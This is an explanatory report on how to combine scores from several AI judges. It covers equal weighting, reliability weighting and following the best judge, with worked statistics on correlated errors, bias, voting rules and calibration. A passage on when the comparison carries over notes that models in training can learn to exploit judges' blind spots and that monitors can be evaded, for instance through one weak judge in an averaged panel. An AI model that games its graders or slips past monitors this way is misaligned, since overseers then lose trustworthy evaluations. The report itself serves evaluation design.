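# Weighting several AI judges by reliability versus trusting only the best one

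## The question and the three rules it compares

An AI judge, also called a grader or verifier, is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Most judges are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, that follow written grading instructions. Others are reward models, which are trained to rate the quality of an answer with a single number. Several judges scoring the same items form a panel, and whoever runs the panel has to combine the scores for each item into one. They can weight every judge equally, give more reliable judges more weight, or use only the best judge's score.

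Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when they built *CAREBench*, a test of how language models respond to prompts that carry a risk to children. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score each response from 1, harmless, to 5, illegal or openly helpful to someone who means harm. The final score is a weighted average in which Opus counts for 70%, GPT-5.4 for 25% and Gemini for 5%, and a response fails if it scores 1.7 or above. They chose the weights and the cut-off that best matched human labels, mostly from parents. They also re-scored the benchmark with a plain average and with each judge alone.

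Take two invented responses. On one of them Opus gives 1, GPT-5.4 gives 4 and Gemini gives 2. On the other Opus again gives 1, but GPT-5.4 gives 2 and Gemini gives 4. A plain average cannot tell these apart: both come to 2.33, and both fail. Under the CAREBench weights, the response that GPT-5.4 marked down scores 1.8 and fails, while the one that Gemini marked down scores 1.4 and passes. And if Opus has the best record of the three, as its weight suggests, a developer who follows Opus alone passes both. (The 1.7 cut-off belongs to the weighted score, so a fair contest would refit it for each rule. The rules would still disagree about whose low opinion of a response matters.)

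### What judges do, and why people use several

Some AI judges give a numerical score, some return pass or fail, and some pick the better of two answers or call a tie. Judges are most often used in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, where an unreliable judge makes the rankings noisy. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, study judges that look through screenshots of an AI agent operating a phone and decide whether it finished its task. Hand-written checks can also do this, but someone has to write them for each task.

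Judges also choose among answers. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) have a model write 128 candidate solutions to a mathematics, coding or puzzle problem and then judge its own work to pick one. A mistake in that final judgment affects one choice, but if the model instead discards partial solutions while it is still working, a mistake affects everything it builds on the ones it kept.

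In training, the judge's score serves as the reward, which pushes the model towards whatever scored well. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) separates this use from stand-alone assessment. The distinction matters because an error in the reward changes the model rather than just misdescribing it. Finally, a judge can monitor a running system for rare bad behaviour. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes judges of this general sort for continuous checks on whether a deployed system complies with its rules.

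People turn to panels mainly because single judges have known biases. Some favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. Judges also tend to favour their own model's work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports that judges rank answers from their own exact model higher than other judges rank the same answers, and it recommends using judges from several model families. Similarly, Verga and colleagues (2024), as described in *Who judges the judges?*, proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of lighter models from unrelated families. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) also take their three judges of translation quality from three providers.

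*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests the simpler intuition that more judges should always help, so nine should be far more reliable than one. A panel can also reveal disagreement, which a single judge cannot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, advises treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium. That advice is sound only if the judges do not all make the same mistakes.

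### Reliability, random error and bias

In this report, the reliability of a numerical estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, as in research on the senses. The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, so reliability falls as the errors scatter more. The reliability of a verdict such as pass or fail is how often it is right. Some writers on AI judges define reliability differently. For example, Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calls a judge reliable when its ratings distinguish well between better and worse items, which a judge can do while scoring everything too low.

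Under the numerical definition, a judge that scores every answer exactly two points too high is as reliable as a judge can be, because its errors do not vary. Reliability therefore needs a second concept alongside it.

Random error is the part of a judge's error that changes each time it scores. If a developer asks the same language model to score the same answer ten times, the scores will usually differ a little, because the model normally generates text partly at random. Averaging the ten scores reduces this error. Bias is the part that averaging doesn't remove. It may be constant, as when a judge scores everything too high, or it may appear only for certain answers, such as long ones or ones written by the judge's own model.

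Buvanesh and colleagues draw this distinction between the mistakes of their self-judging models. Suppose a judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one many times. If it prefers the incorrect one in three runs out of ten, a majority vote over more runs will usually correct the mistake, but if it does so in nine out of ten, more runs only make the wrong ranking more certain.

Adding test items does not remove bias either, because a lenient judge is lenient on every item. Using different judges may help, since one judge's leniency can offset another's severity, but this reduces only the part of the bias on which the judges differ. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *CyclicJudge*. They measure each judge's bias relative to the panel's mean score, which already includes any bias that all the judges share. A panel can therefore have very little random error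 and very little disagreement, and still be wrong in the same direction every time.

### The three rules

- Equal weighting takes a plain average of the scores, or a majority vote when the judges return verdicts. It requires no knowledge of the judges at all.
- Reliability weighting also combines every judge, but gives more weight to the more reliable ones. It needs an estimate of how reliable each judge is, and not just an order of merit. Researchers on the senses know the version for independent numerical estimates as the maximum-likelihood rule.
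- The best-judge rule follows the single most reliable judge and ignores the others. All it needs to get right is which judge comes first.

Equal weighting and the best-judge rule are the two ends of one scale. Equal weighting gives every judge the same weight, and the best-judge rule gives one judge all the weight. The CAREBench weights lie between them, much closer to the best-judge rule. So the practical question is often how unequal the weights should be.

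A panel of three judges also needs three judgments for every item, while the best-judge rule needs one. A developer who can run three judgments per item might instead run the best judge three times and average the results, which reduces that judge's random error but not its bias. Comparing a panel with a single run of its best member gives the panel the advantage of more judgments, unless the comparison accounts for the difference.

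Someone also has to estimate how reliable the judges are. The usual way is to check each judge on a calibration set, a collection of items with known correct answers or human labels standing in for them. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did this. Ahn instead estimates reliability from the pattern of the judges' ratings, which avoids the need for human labelling but cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share.

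### What the two-handed experiment seems to suggest

Statistical theory favours combining independent sources whose reliability is known. One experiment on people seems to count against this, or at least against the idea that a well-adapted system would combine them. In *Bimanual proprioception*, Wong, Wilson and colleagues (2013) had people judge the position of a handle with the left hand, the right hand and both. The felt position of each hand is a cue, the term in perception research for a source of sensory information about a quantity, and it comes from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking. Two-handed judgments were about as precise as those made with each person's better arm alone. The preprint and the 2014 journal version both conclude that the nervous system identifies the better arm and essentially ignores the other.

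This system has two noisy sources of unequal quality, apparently has information about which is better, and follows that one. This suggests that a developer with three judges should also follow only the best one.

The experiment by Wong and colleagues tested how people combine cues. It can't settle which rule gives the smallest error, because that depends on the statistics of the sources, regardless of how people use them. The researchers compared participants with a calculated optimum and were surprised that they fell short of it. On this reading, the finding is closer to a report that people waste information than to a recommendation to do as they did.

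To get from the arms to a policy for AI judges, one needs a further premise: that the brain ignores the weaker arm for a good reason, and that the reason applies to judges too. There could be such a reason. Combining might cost the brain something, or the signals from the two arms might overlap so much that the weaker one adds little. But Wong and colleagues also raise the possibility that people simply have little practice at this particular task, and a lack of practice would be no reason for anyone to copy them. (The caution applies equally in the other direction. Had people combined the two arms perfectly, that would not have shown that three language models deserve the same treatment.)

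### When the comparison carries over

How far a lesson about cues applies to AI judges depends on four conditions. The standard argument for weighting by reliability depends on the same conditions, so if one fails, both the argument and the analogy between cues and judges are weaker.

The sources must measure the same thing, as two hands do when they feel the position of one handle. Three judges asked whether a response is acceptable may each have a slightly different quality in mind. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave all their judges the same scoring prompt and human-labelled examples similar to the response being judged, which should draw them towards a common standard. But the standard itself is imprecise. When a second parent relabelled a sample of the responses, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. A judge that disagrees with the others might be measuring the same quality badly or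 a different quality well, and its record on a calibration set will not show which.

Their errors must be independent. Error correlation is the degree to which two sources err on the same items and in the same direction. Even two arms may not err independently, because both are attached to one torso and their signals may share pathways in the nervous system. AI judges have more obvious reasons to err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge that relies on its own answer to a question will mark a wrong answer right whenever it makes the same mistake itself. A second judge with the same misconception will then agree with the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests other possible causes, including that the judges all read the grading instructions too literally, miss conventions that the human raters never wrote down, or avoid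 giving top marks. Its data cannot separate these causes.

Someone must know the judges' reliabilities, and those reliabilities must stay the same. The explanation Wong and colleagues favour assumes that people know in advance which of their arms is the better one. A developer has only a calibration set, often a small one, and the judge that did best on it may not do best on the next task. According to Ahn, the most reliable judge on one dimension of quality can be among the least reliable on another. *Who can we trust?* (2026), however, reports that a single reliability figure per judge is often enough across different aspects of quality. Both could be true of different judges and tasks, so the developer has to check. Providers also update their models, and an old version's record is weak evidence about its replacement.

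The last condition is that nobody is trying to fool the sources. A handle does not move to mislead the hand holding it, but a model in training can come to mislead its judges without intending to, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including answers that exploit a judge's blind spots. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, randomly varies the judge's prompt on each call so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed wording. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer and phone interfaces, still lists keeping a judge robust under sustained training as an open problem. A monitor may also face deliberate evasion. Under the best-judge rule, a model has only one judge to fool, but under a plain average, a large enough error in one weak judge may be enough to get past the whole panel.

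## What theory says when each judge's reliability is known

The idealised case, in which a developer knows exactly how large each judge's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated, shows how much combining judges can help and when it stops helping. No developer knows these things exactly, and measuring them takes resources.

### Two independent scores

Two judges mark an essay out of 100. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of their errors, which is the square root of the variance and roughly the size of a typical error, is 10 points for the better judge and 12 for the other. These numbers are not far from the average errors that Wong and colleagues measured for people's right and left hands, 10.9 and 12.2 millimetres.

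Give the better judge a weight of w and the other a weight of 1 − w. The weights have to add up to one, or the combined score would be off on average even though neither judge is. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two standard deviations. Because the errors are independent, the variances simply add, each multiplied by the square of its judge's weight:

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

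w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

A judge's reliability is one divided by its variance, and its weight is its share of the total reliability. In the example, the better judge gets a weight of 144/244, or 59%. The combined score's reliability is the sum of the judges' reliabilities, 1/100 + 1/144, or about 1/59, so its variance is about 59 and its standard deviation is 7.68.

Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, give the same rule, inverse-variance weighting, for any number of independent, unbiased cues. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rule also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the true value that would make the observed scores most probable. Otherwise, it is still the best weighted average, but another way of combining the scores might be better.

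Using the better judge alone leaves an error of 10. A plain average reduces it to 7.81, and the ideal weights reduce it to 7.68, so nearly all of the benefit comes from including the second judge. The exact weights matter little because the variance, plotted against w, is a parabola, which is flat near the bottom. A weight that differs from the ideal by d adds d²(σ₁² + σ₂²) to the variance. A plain average differs by 0.09, which adds 2 to a variance of 59. Even if a developer mixed up the judges and gave 59% to the worse one, the error would be 8.18. Any weight on the better judge between 18% and 100% beats using that judge alone.

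Those figures compare two judgments with one, but the developer could have used the second judgment for another run of the better judge. If all of that judge's error changed from run to run, averaging two runs would reduce it from 10 to 7.07, which is better than adding the weaker judge. Suppose instead that the error of 10 combines a part of 6 that changes from run to run and a part of 8 that the judge repeats whenever it sees the same essay. Then a second run would reduce the error only to 9.06, and adding the weaker judge would be better.

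### When one judge is much better

The result changes as the gap between the judges widens. In the table, the better judge's error stays at 10 while the other judge's error increases.

| Weaker judge's error | Ideal weight on better judge | Error, plain average | Error, ideal weights | Gain of ideal weights over best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7.07 | 7.07 | 29% |
| 12 | 59% | 7.81 | 7.68 | 23% |
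| 17.3 | 75% | 10.00 | 8.66 | 13% |
| 20 | 80% | 11.18 | 8.94 | 11% |
| 30 | 90% | 15.81 | 9.49 | 5% |

The plain average has a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4, which exceeds σ₁² when σ₂² is more than three times σ₁². Equal weighting is therefore less accurate than the better judge alone when the weaker judge's typical error is more than √3, or about 1.73, times the better judge's.

The choice of weights therefore matters most when combining judges helps least. If two judges have errors of 10 and 30, averaging them does far worse than using the better judge alone, and weighting them perfectly does only 5% better. Trusting only the best judge thus achieves most of the accuracy of perfect weighting without any weights.

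Scheller and Nardini (2023) point out in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* that when two sensory cues differ a lot in reliability, the largest possible benefit from combining them can be smaller than the measurement error. An experimenter then cannot tell a person who combines the cues ideally from one who follows the better cue. The same applies to AI judges. When one judge is far better than the rest, theory predicts that a weighted panel will roughly tie with that judge, so a tie is no evidence against weighting.

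### When the judges err together

Independence has done a lot of work so far. Let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together in proportion. The variance of the combined score gains a third term:

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Minimising it in the same way gives a new weight for the better judge, and a new smallest variance:

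w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

smallest variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023), a study of economic forecasts, traces this result to Bates and Granger (1969). With errors of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, the better judge's weight rises from 59% to 68%, and the combined error is 9.33, so most of the benefit of the second judge is lost. The next table adds two stronger correlations and a column for a developer who keeps the 59% weight that would be right for independent judges.

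| Error correlation | Best judge alone | Plain average | Weights that ignore the correlation | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.81 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.54 | 9.38 | 9.33 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 10.54 | 10.36 | 10.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.72 | 10.55 | 9.89 |

For this pair, a plain average does worse than the best judge once the correlation passes 0.65. The weights that ignore the correlation do worse than the best judge once it passes about 0.71. So a developer who weights each judge by its individual record can do worse than the best judge, even when those records are perfectly accurate.

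*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives a limit on how much ignoring the correlation can increase the variance. For two judges, the variance is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the ideal, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is a third more variance than the ideal, and the actual increase in the example is about 1%. At 0.9, the limit is more than five times the ideal variance.

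In the row for 0.83, the ideal weight on the weaker judge reaches zero, so the best-judge rule is optimal. This happens whenever ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 10/12. For example, suppose the second judge copies the first judge's score and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 6.6. The second judge then has an error of 12 and a correlation of 0.83 with the first. Its score contains nothing about the essay that the first judge's score doesn't, so there is no reason to consult it.

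Above that point, the ideal weight on the weaker judge is negative, so a higher mark from that judge lowers the combined score. This works because two judges this highly correlated usually overshoot or undershoot together, and the weaker one tends to miss by more. The difference between their scores is then a clue to how far both have missed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the weaker judge's error is always exactly 1.2 times the better judge's. If the better judge gives an essay 65 and the weaker one gives it 66, their errors must be 5 and 6, and the essay deserves 60. The formula gives the same answer, with a weight of 6 on the better judge and −5 on the weaker one.

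This result is sensitive to small errors in the multiple. If the true multiple were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same two scores would mean that the essay deserves 55. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights are least stable in this region, where the correlation is close to 1 and the two errors are of similar size.

With perfect knowledge, the ideal combination is never worse than the best judge, whatever the correlation, because it can always give that judge all the weight. Claeskens and colleagues prove this for any number of unbiased sources. Correlation limits how much better the combination can be. If nine independent judges each have an error of 10, their average has an error of 3.33. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average rises to 7.45, and adding more judges of the same kind can't bring it below 7.07.

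### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Many judges return only a verdict, so the developer counts votes instead of averaging scores. Suppose that half of all answers deserve to pass, that the judges err independently, and that each judge has a known chance of being right, which is the same for good and bad answers.

A pass from a judge that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely if the answer is good as if it is bad, because 90% divided by 10% is 9. A pass from a 70% judge is only 70/30, or 2.33, times as likely. These ratios are the odds that each judge is right. Independence allows the developer to multiply them together, dividing instead of multiplying for each judge that voted to fail, and to pass the answer if the result is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each judge then has a weight that depends only on its own chance of being right, p:

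weight = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The developer adds up the weights on each side, and the heavier side wins. A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time has 0.85, and one that is right half the time has zero. A judge that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, established that under these assumptions no other rule is right more often than the log-odds rule. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. They pair every possible pattern of right and wrong judges with its opposite, in which each right judge is wrong and each wrong judge is right. A rule that treats pass and fail alike must get one pattern in each pair right and the other wrong, and the log-odds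 rule gets the more likely one right. They also note that the assumption of equal numbers of good and bad answers is easy to relax, since the developer can estimate the true proportion from data. The main restriction is the assumption that the judges are independent.

With three judges, the weights only determine which of two rules applies, as Berend and Sapir note in *Between the expert and majority rules*. Either one judge outweighs the other two combined, which gives the best-judge rule, or any two outweigh the third, which gives a majority vote. If the judges in CAREBench returned only verdicts, for example, their weights would give the same result as following Opus alone.

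With three judges, the best one should overrule the other two if its odds of being right exceed the product of theirs. If the judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the best judge's odds are 9 and the product of the other odds is 5.44, so the ideal weighted vote always follows the best judge and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 86.8% of the time. The two rules differ only when both weaker judges oppose the best one. They are right to do so in 4.9% of all cases and wrong in 8.1%, which makes the majority vote 3.2 percentage points less accurate.

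If the best judge is right only 80% of the time, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, low enough that a majority vote does better. The two weaker judges correct the best one in 9.8% of cases and mislead the panel in 7.2%, so the majority vote is right 82.6% of the time. The two methods are equally accurate when the best judge is right about 84.5% of the time.

With larger panels, a weighted vote can fall between following the best judge and taking a plain majority. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and four are right 70% of the time. Three of the weaker judges can't overrule the best one if the fourth agrees with it, but all four together can, since their combined weight is 3.39 against 2.20. This rule is right 91.7% of the time, and its gain over the best judge alone comes entirely from the rare cases when all four weaker judges disagree with that judge. A plain majority of the five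 is right only 89.0% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone.

Berend and Sapir reproduce a simulation of how often each rule is optimal when each judge's accuracy is picked at random between 50% and 100%. With three judges, following the best is optimal in 67.5% of cases and a majority vote in the other 32.5%. With five judges, following the best is optimal in 19.9% of cases and a majority of all five in 2.2%, so most of the time some intermediate rule is better than both. Random accuracies produce many panels whose judges differ widely in quality. If a developer picks three judges of similar quality, a majority vote is likely to be optimal more often than these figures suggest.

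A developer committed to majority voting will improve accuracy by adding two judges if their combined log-odds weight exceeds that of the best judge already on the panel, as Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* This can hold even if both new judges are less accurate than every judge already on it. For instance, adding judges with accuracies of 60% and 65% to a single 70% judge raises accuracy from 70% to 71.9%.

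### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

If all the judges are equally good, their log-odds weights are equal too, and the ideal rule is a plain majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, covers this case. It says that if every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then larger odd-numbered groups are right more often, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three judges, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine. Nine such judges can therefore match a single judge who is right 90% of the time, provided their errors are independent.

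Judges are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, warn that voters aren't necessarily independent just because they don't influence one another. Voters who have never met can share misleading evidence or ways of thinking, and then they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The same is true of AI judges that learned from similar data, even if they never see each other's verdicts.

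As an invented example, suppose 20% of answers contain something that misleads all the judges, such as a confident citation of a source that doesn't exist. Each judge is right 10% of the time on these answers and 85% of the time on the rest, with independent errors within each group. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right only 79.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% if all errors were independent. Adding more judges can never raise this above 80%, because a large panel gets the misleading answers wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a general theorem of this kind: accuracy rises with the size of the group but levels off at a limit set by how often the shared circumstances are misleading.

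Judges can also err together because some of them follow others. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, show that if each judge's own ability stays the same, no pattern of following can beat independent votes under the ideal rule. It can, however, rescue a bad rule. If two 70% judges simply copy a 90% judge, a majority vote of the three rises from 86.8% to 90%. With an 80% judge in the lead, copying lowers it from 82.6% to 80%. For a developer who can choose the rule freely, this is an argument against showing judges one another's verdicts before they vote. (It does not cover discussion that makes the judges better at the task, which the model leaves out.)

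### Why scores and confidence help

The results for scores and verdicts seem to conflict. When scores are independent, a second judge always adds something, however weak it is, but the verdicts of two 70% judges add nothing to those of a 90% judge. With only two judges, no way of combining bare verdicts beats the better judge, because the developer should side with that judge whenever the two disagree.

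This happens because a verdict omits some of the judge's information. Suppose each judge forms an internal score, equal to the truth plus bell-curve noise, and votes pass if the score is above the midpoint between good and bad. The vote doesn't show how far the score was from the midpoint. If the best judge's score is barely above it and a weaker judge's score is far below it, the weaker judge may well be right, but a developer who sees only the votes can't identify these cases.

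If the developer sees the judges' scores and not just their votes, combining a 90% judge with a 70% judge by inverse-variance weighting gives the right answer 91.7% of the time. Adding a second 70% judge raises this to 93.1%, whereas no rule can exceed 90% using only the three judges' votes. But a plain average of the same three scores is right only 85.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote, because the weaker judges' scores are sometimes wildly wrong and a plain average doesn't reduce their weight.

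A judge's stated confidence can also set the weight of its vote. If a judge is 60% sure that an answer should pass, and has been right in 60% of such cases, its vote on this answer should get the weight of a 60% judge, whatever its overall record. Say the best judge passes an answer with 60% confidence, and two others fail it with 70% confidence each. The weights total 0.41 for passing and 1.69 for failing, so the answer fails, with a 78% probability that this verdict is correct. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe this as the theoretically optimal method if the confidence ratings are independent and accurate.

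Accuracy is a demanding condition, but some inaccuracies are harmless. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making*, which models how people decide in groups, adds up the members' confidence in log-odds units and multiplies the total by an adjustable constant. A positive constant changes how sure the group is but not which side wins, so the verdict stays the same if all the judges exaggerate their log-odds by the same factor. If one judge exaggerates more than the others, however, it gets more weight than its record justifies.

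The scale on which judges report also matters. If each judge reports how far its score is from the line as a multiple of its own typical error, and the developer adds up these reports, each judge is weighted by one over its standard deviation. The ideal weight is one over the variance, so the sum gives the weaker judge too much influence. Once the weaker judge's typical error is more than about 2.4 times the better judge's, the sum is less accurate than the better judge alone. A 90% judge and a 70% judge are just past that point, and together they are right 89.9% of the time. People may have a similar difficulty. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people made a visual judgment together. Pairs with nearly equal ability did better than either member alone if they could talk freely, but pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better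 member.

### A constant bias in one judge

The results so far assume unbiased judges. If one of the independent judges with errors of 10 and 12 also scores every essay 10 points too high, the combined score is too high by 10 points times that judge's weight, on average. The natural measure of error is then the square root of the average squared error, which counts both bias and scatter.

| Which judge is 10 points too high | Best judge alone | Plain average | Inverse-variance weights |
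|---|---|---|---|
| The better judge | 14.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| The weaker judge | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

Here "better" refers to reliability, meaning less scattered scores. Inverse-variance weights ignore bias, so they can favour a judge that is consistently wrong, and the best-judge rule can give such a judge all the weight. If only the weaker judge is biased, the best-judge rule avoids the bias completely, but it still does worse than the plain average unless the bias exceeds 12.5 points, and worse than inverse-variance weights unless it exceeds 15.6. No rule reduces a bias that both judges share, because the weights add up to one.

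A developer who knows the size of a constant bias can subtract it. The bias does no harm if the judges are only choosing the best of several answers, because adding 10 points to every score leaves the order unchanged under all three rules. It can cause serious errors when there is a fixed pass mark.

When judges give pass/fail verdicts, a constant bias makes them lenient or severe. A lenient judge might pass 95% of good answers but also 45% of bad ones. If good and bad answers are equally common, this judge is right 75% of the time, and the log-odds rule would give all its votes the weight of a 75% judge. But its fails are more informative than its passes. A good answer is only about twice as likely as a bad one to pass, while a bad answer is eleven times as likely as a good one to fail. On the log-odds scale, a fail should count about three times as much as a pass. A majority vote counts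 them equally, and a developer who follows this judge alone lets through nearly half of the bad answers.

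## What changes when reliability has to be estimated

A developer who tests judges on a calibration set learns only roughly how reliable they are. Reliability weighting then uses weights that are somewhat wrong, and the best-judge rule sometimes picks the wrong judge. Equal weighting avoids both errors because it uses no estimates, so it can beat rules that would be better if the judges' reliability were known exactly.

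### What estimated weights cost

Take the two essay judges again, with independent errors of 10 and 12 points. The developer has each judge mark n essays whose correct marks are known, measures the variance of its errors, and weights it by one over that variance. Knapp (2023), in *The Common Mean Problem and Inference in Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Model*, gives an approximation, due to Meier (1953), for the variance that results. With two judges it reduces to

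variance ≈ smallest possible variance × (1 + 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1))

where w is the ideal weight on the better judge.

The extra term comes from noise in the measured variances. If errors follow a bell curve, a variance measured on 30 essays is typically off by about 26%, and the ratio of two such variances by about 37%. The better judge's weight, w, depends only on that ratio, and a small proportional error in the ratio changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. The estimated weight therefore typically misses the ideal 59% by 9 percentage points. A plain average, which gives the better judge 50%, also misses by 9 points, so the two methods are equally accurate at about 30 essays.

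| Calibration essays | Error, plain average | Error, estimated weights | Error, judge that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.81 | 8.08 | 10.64 |
| 30 | 7.81 | 7.81 | 10.36 |
| 100 | 7.81 | 7.72 | 10.08 |
| Reliability known exactly | 7.81 | 7.68 | 10.00 |

The break-even point depends on how much the judges' errors differ in size. With errors of 10 and 11 it is about 110 essays, and with errors of 10 and 15 it is only about six, though the approximation is crude for so few essays. Unequal weights therefore need the most data when the judges are similar, which is also when they improve the result least. Ahn proves a break-even theorem of this kind for panels of AI judges. If a judge makes mostly small errors and an occasional huge one, its measured variance is less stable, and the developer needs more essays than these estimates.

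Estimating the correlations between judges adds even more error. Suppose nine judges are equally good and independent, but the developer doesn't know this and has 30 calibration essays. Weighting by measured variances alone raises the variance of the panel's score by about 6%. Estimating all the correlations as well raises it by about 40%, because the developer is fitting eight free weights to 30 data points. With 300 essays, that 40% increase falls to about 3%.

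Claeskens and colleagues simulated combining two forecasts using 30 past observations, a million times for each setting. When the forecasts were equally accurate, weights that used the estimated correlation had a variance 3% to 4% higher than a plain average. Weights that ignored the correlation did almost as well as the average, partly because the forecasts' errors were correlated, so shifting weight between them changed little. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of estimated weights had a lower variance than the average, by about 14% without the correlation and 16% with it in the most favourable case. They also prove that if the weights and the scores come from the same data, the combined score can be biased even when every source is unbiased. A developer can avoid this by estimating the weights on separate items.

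Estimated weights can also become very lopsided. Knapp combines results from the placebo groups of eight trials of the drug amlodipine. Under inverse-variance weighting, one trial with 48 patients gets 97.8% of the weight because its measured variance is far lower than the others'. Allowing the true results to differ between trials adds the same amount to every trial's variance, which reduces the 48-patient trial's weight to 26.5%.

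A developer can do something similar with judges. If two judges have measured errors of 5 and 15, their weights are 90% and 10%. Adding 100 to each variance, to allow for errors that the calibration set might have missed, changes the weights to 72% and 28%. How much to add is a matter of judgment, but it is sensible to make the weights somewhat more equal when the calibration set is small.

### Picking the wrong judge

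Trusting only the best judge requires less information than weighting, but a developer can still pick the wrong judge. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 75%, their errors are independent, and the developer tests both on 100 answers. On average, the better judge gets five more right. But the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of 5.9, so the worse judge scores higher in about 18% of tests and ties in about 5%. A developer who breaks ties with a coin flip therefore picks the wrong judge about one time in five. Reducing that to one time in twenty requires about 375 answers.

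A wrong choice loses five percentage points and happens a fifth of the time, so the developer loses only about one point on average. If the judges differed more in reliability, a wrong choice would lose more points but would also be less likely.

Correlated errors make a second judge less useful, but they also make it easier to tell which judge is better, provided both mark the same answers. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the judges would get many of the same hard answers wrong, and those answers would cancel out when the two are compared. The chance of picking the wrong judge would then fall to about one in nine.

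Weighted voting has its own problem with small calibration sets. A judge that gets ten out of ten right has measured odds of ten to zero, so its log-odds weight is infinite and it overrules any number of other judges. A judge whose true accuracy is 80% gets a perfect record about 11% of the time, and among three such judges there is a 29% chance that at least one does. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every judge's record, which gives a judge with a perfect record odds of 11 to 1 and a weight of 2.4.

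### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the judge with the highest measured accuracy also selects for luck. If two judges are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent bell-curve errors, the higher measurement will on average exceed the true accuracy by 1/√π, or about 0.56, times the standard deviation of the error. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a test of 100 answers gives a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the winner will on average appear to be right about 82% of the time.

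The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. The best of nine equally good 80% judges would appear to be right about 86% of the time. The exaggeration shrinks, but doesn't disappear, when the candidates differ in true accuracy. When choosing between the 80% judge and the 75% judge, the chosen judge's measured accuracy averages 80.6%, while its true accuracy averages 79.0%.

Retesting the winning judge on fresh items removes the exaggeration in its score. Without fresh items, comparing a panel with its best member can be unfair to the panel, because an experimenter who picks the best member from the test results is using information that no developer could have had in advance. Tuning the panel's weights on the test items gives the panel an unfair advantage instead.

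### Estimating reliability without correct answers

Human labels are expensive, so statisticians have developed methods to estimate reliability from the judges' verdicts alone. These methods work because, if judges err independently, reliable judges agree with one another more often than unreliable ones do.

Suppose each judge has the same chance p of being right whether an answer is good or bad. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

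a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

A judge's edge is 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being right, so a judge that guesses has an edge of 0 and one that is always right has an edge of 1. If the correct answers are unknown and the judges err independently, the rate at which two judges agree gives only the product of their edges. A good judge and a poor one can have the same product as two middling ones. Three judges give three products, which are enough to work out all three edges if each judge does better than guessing.

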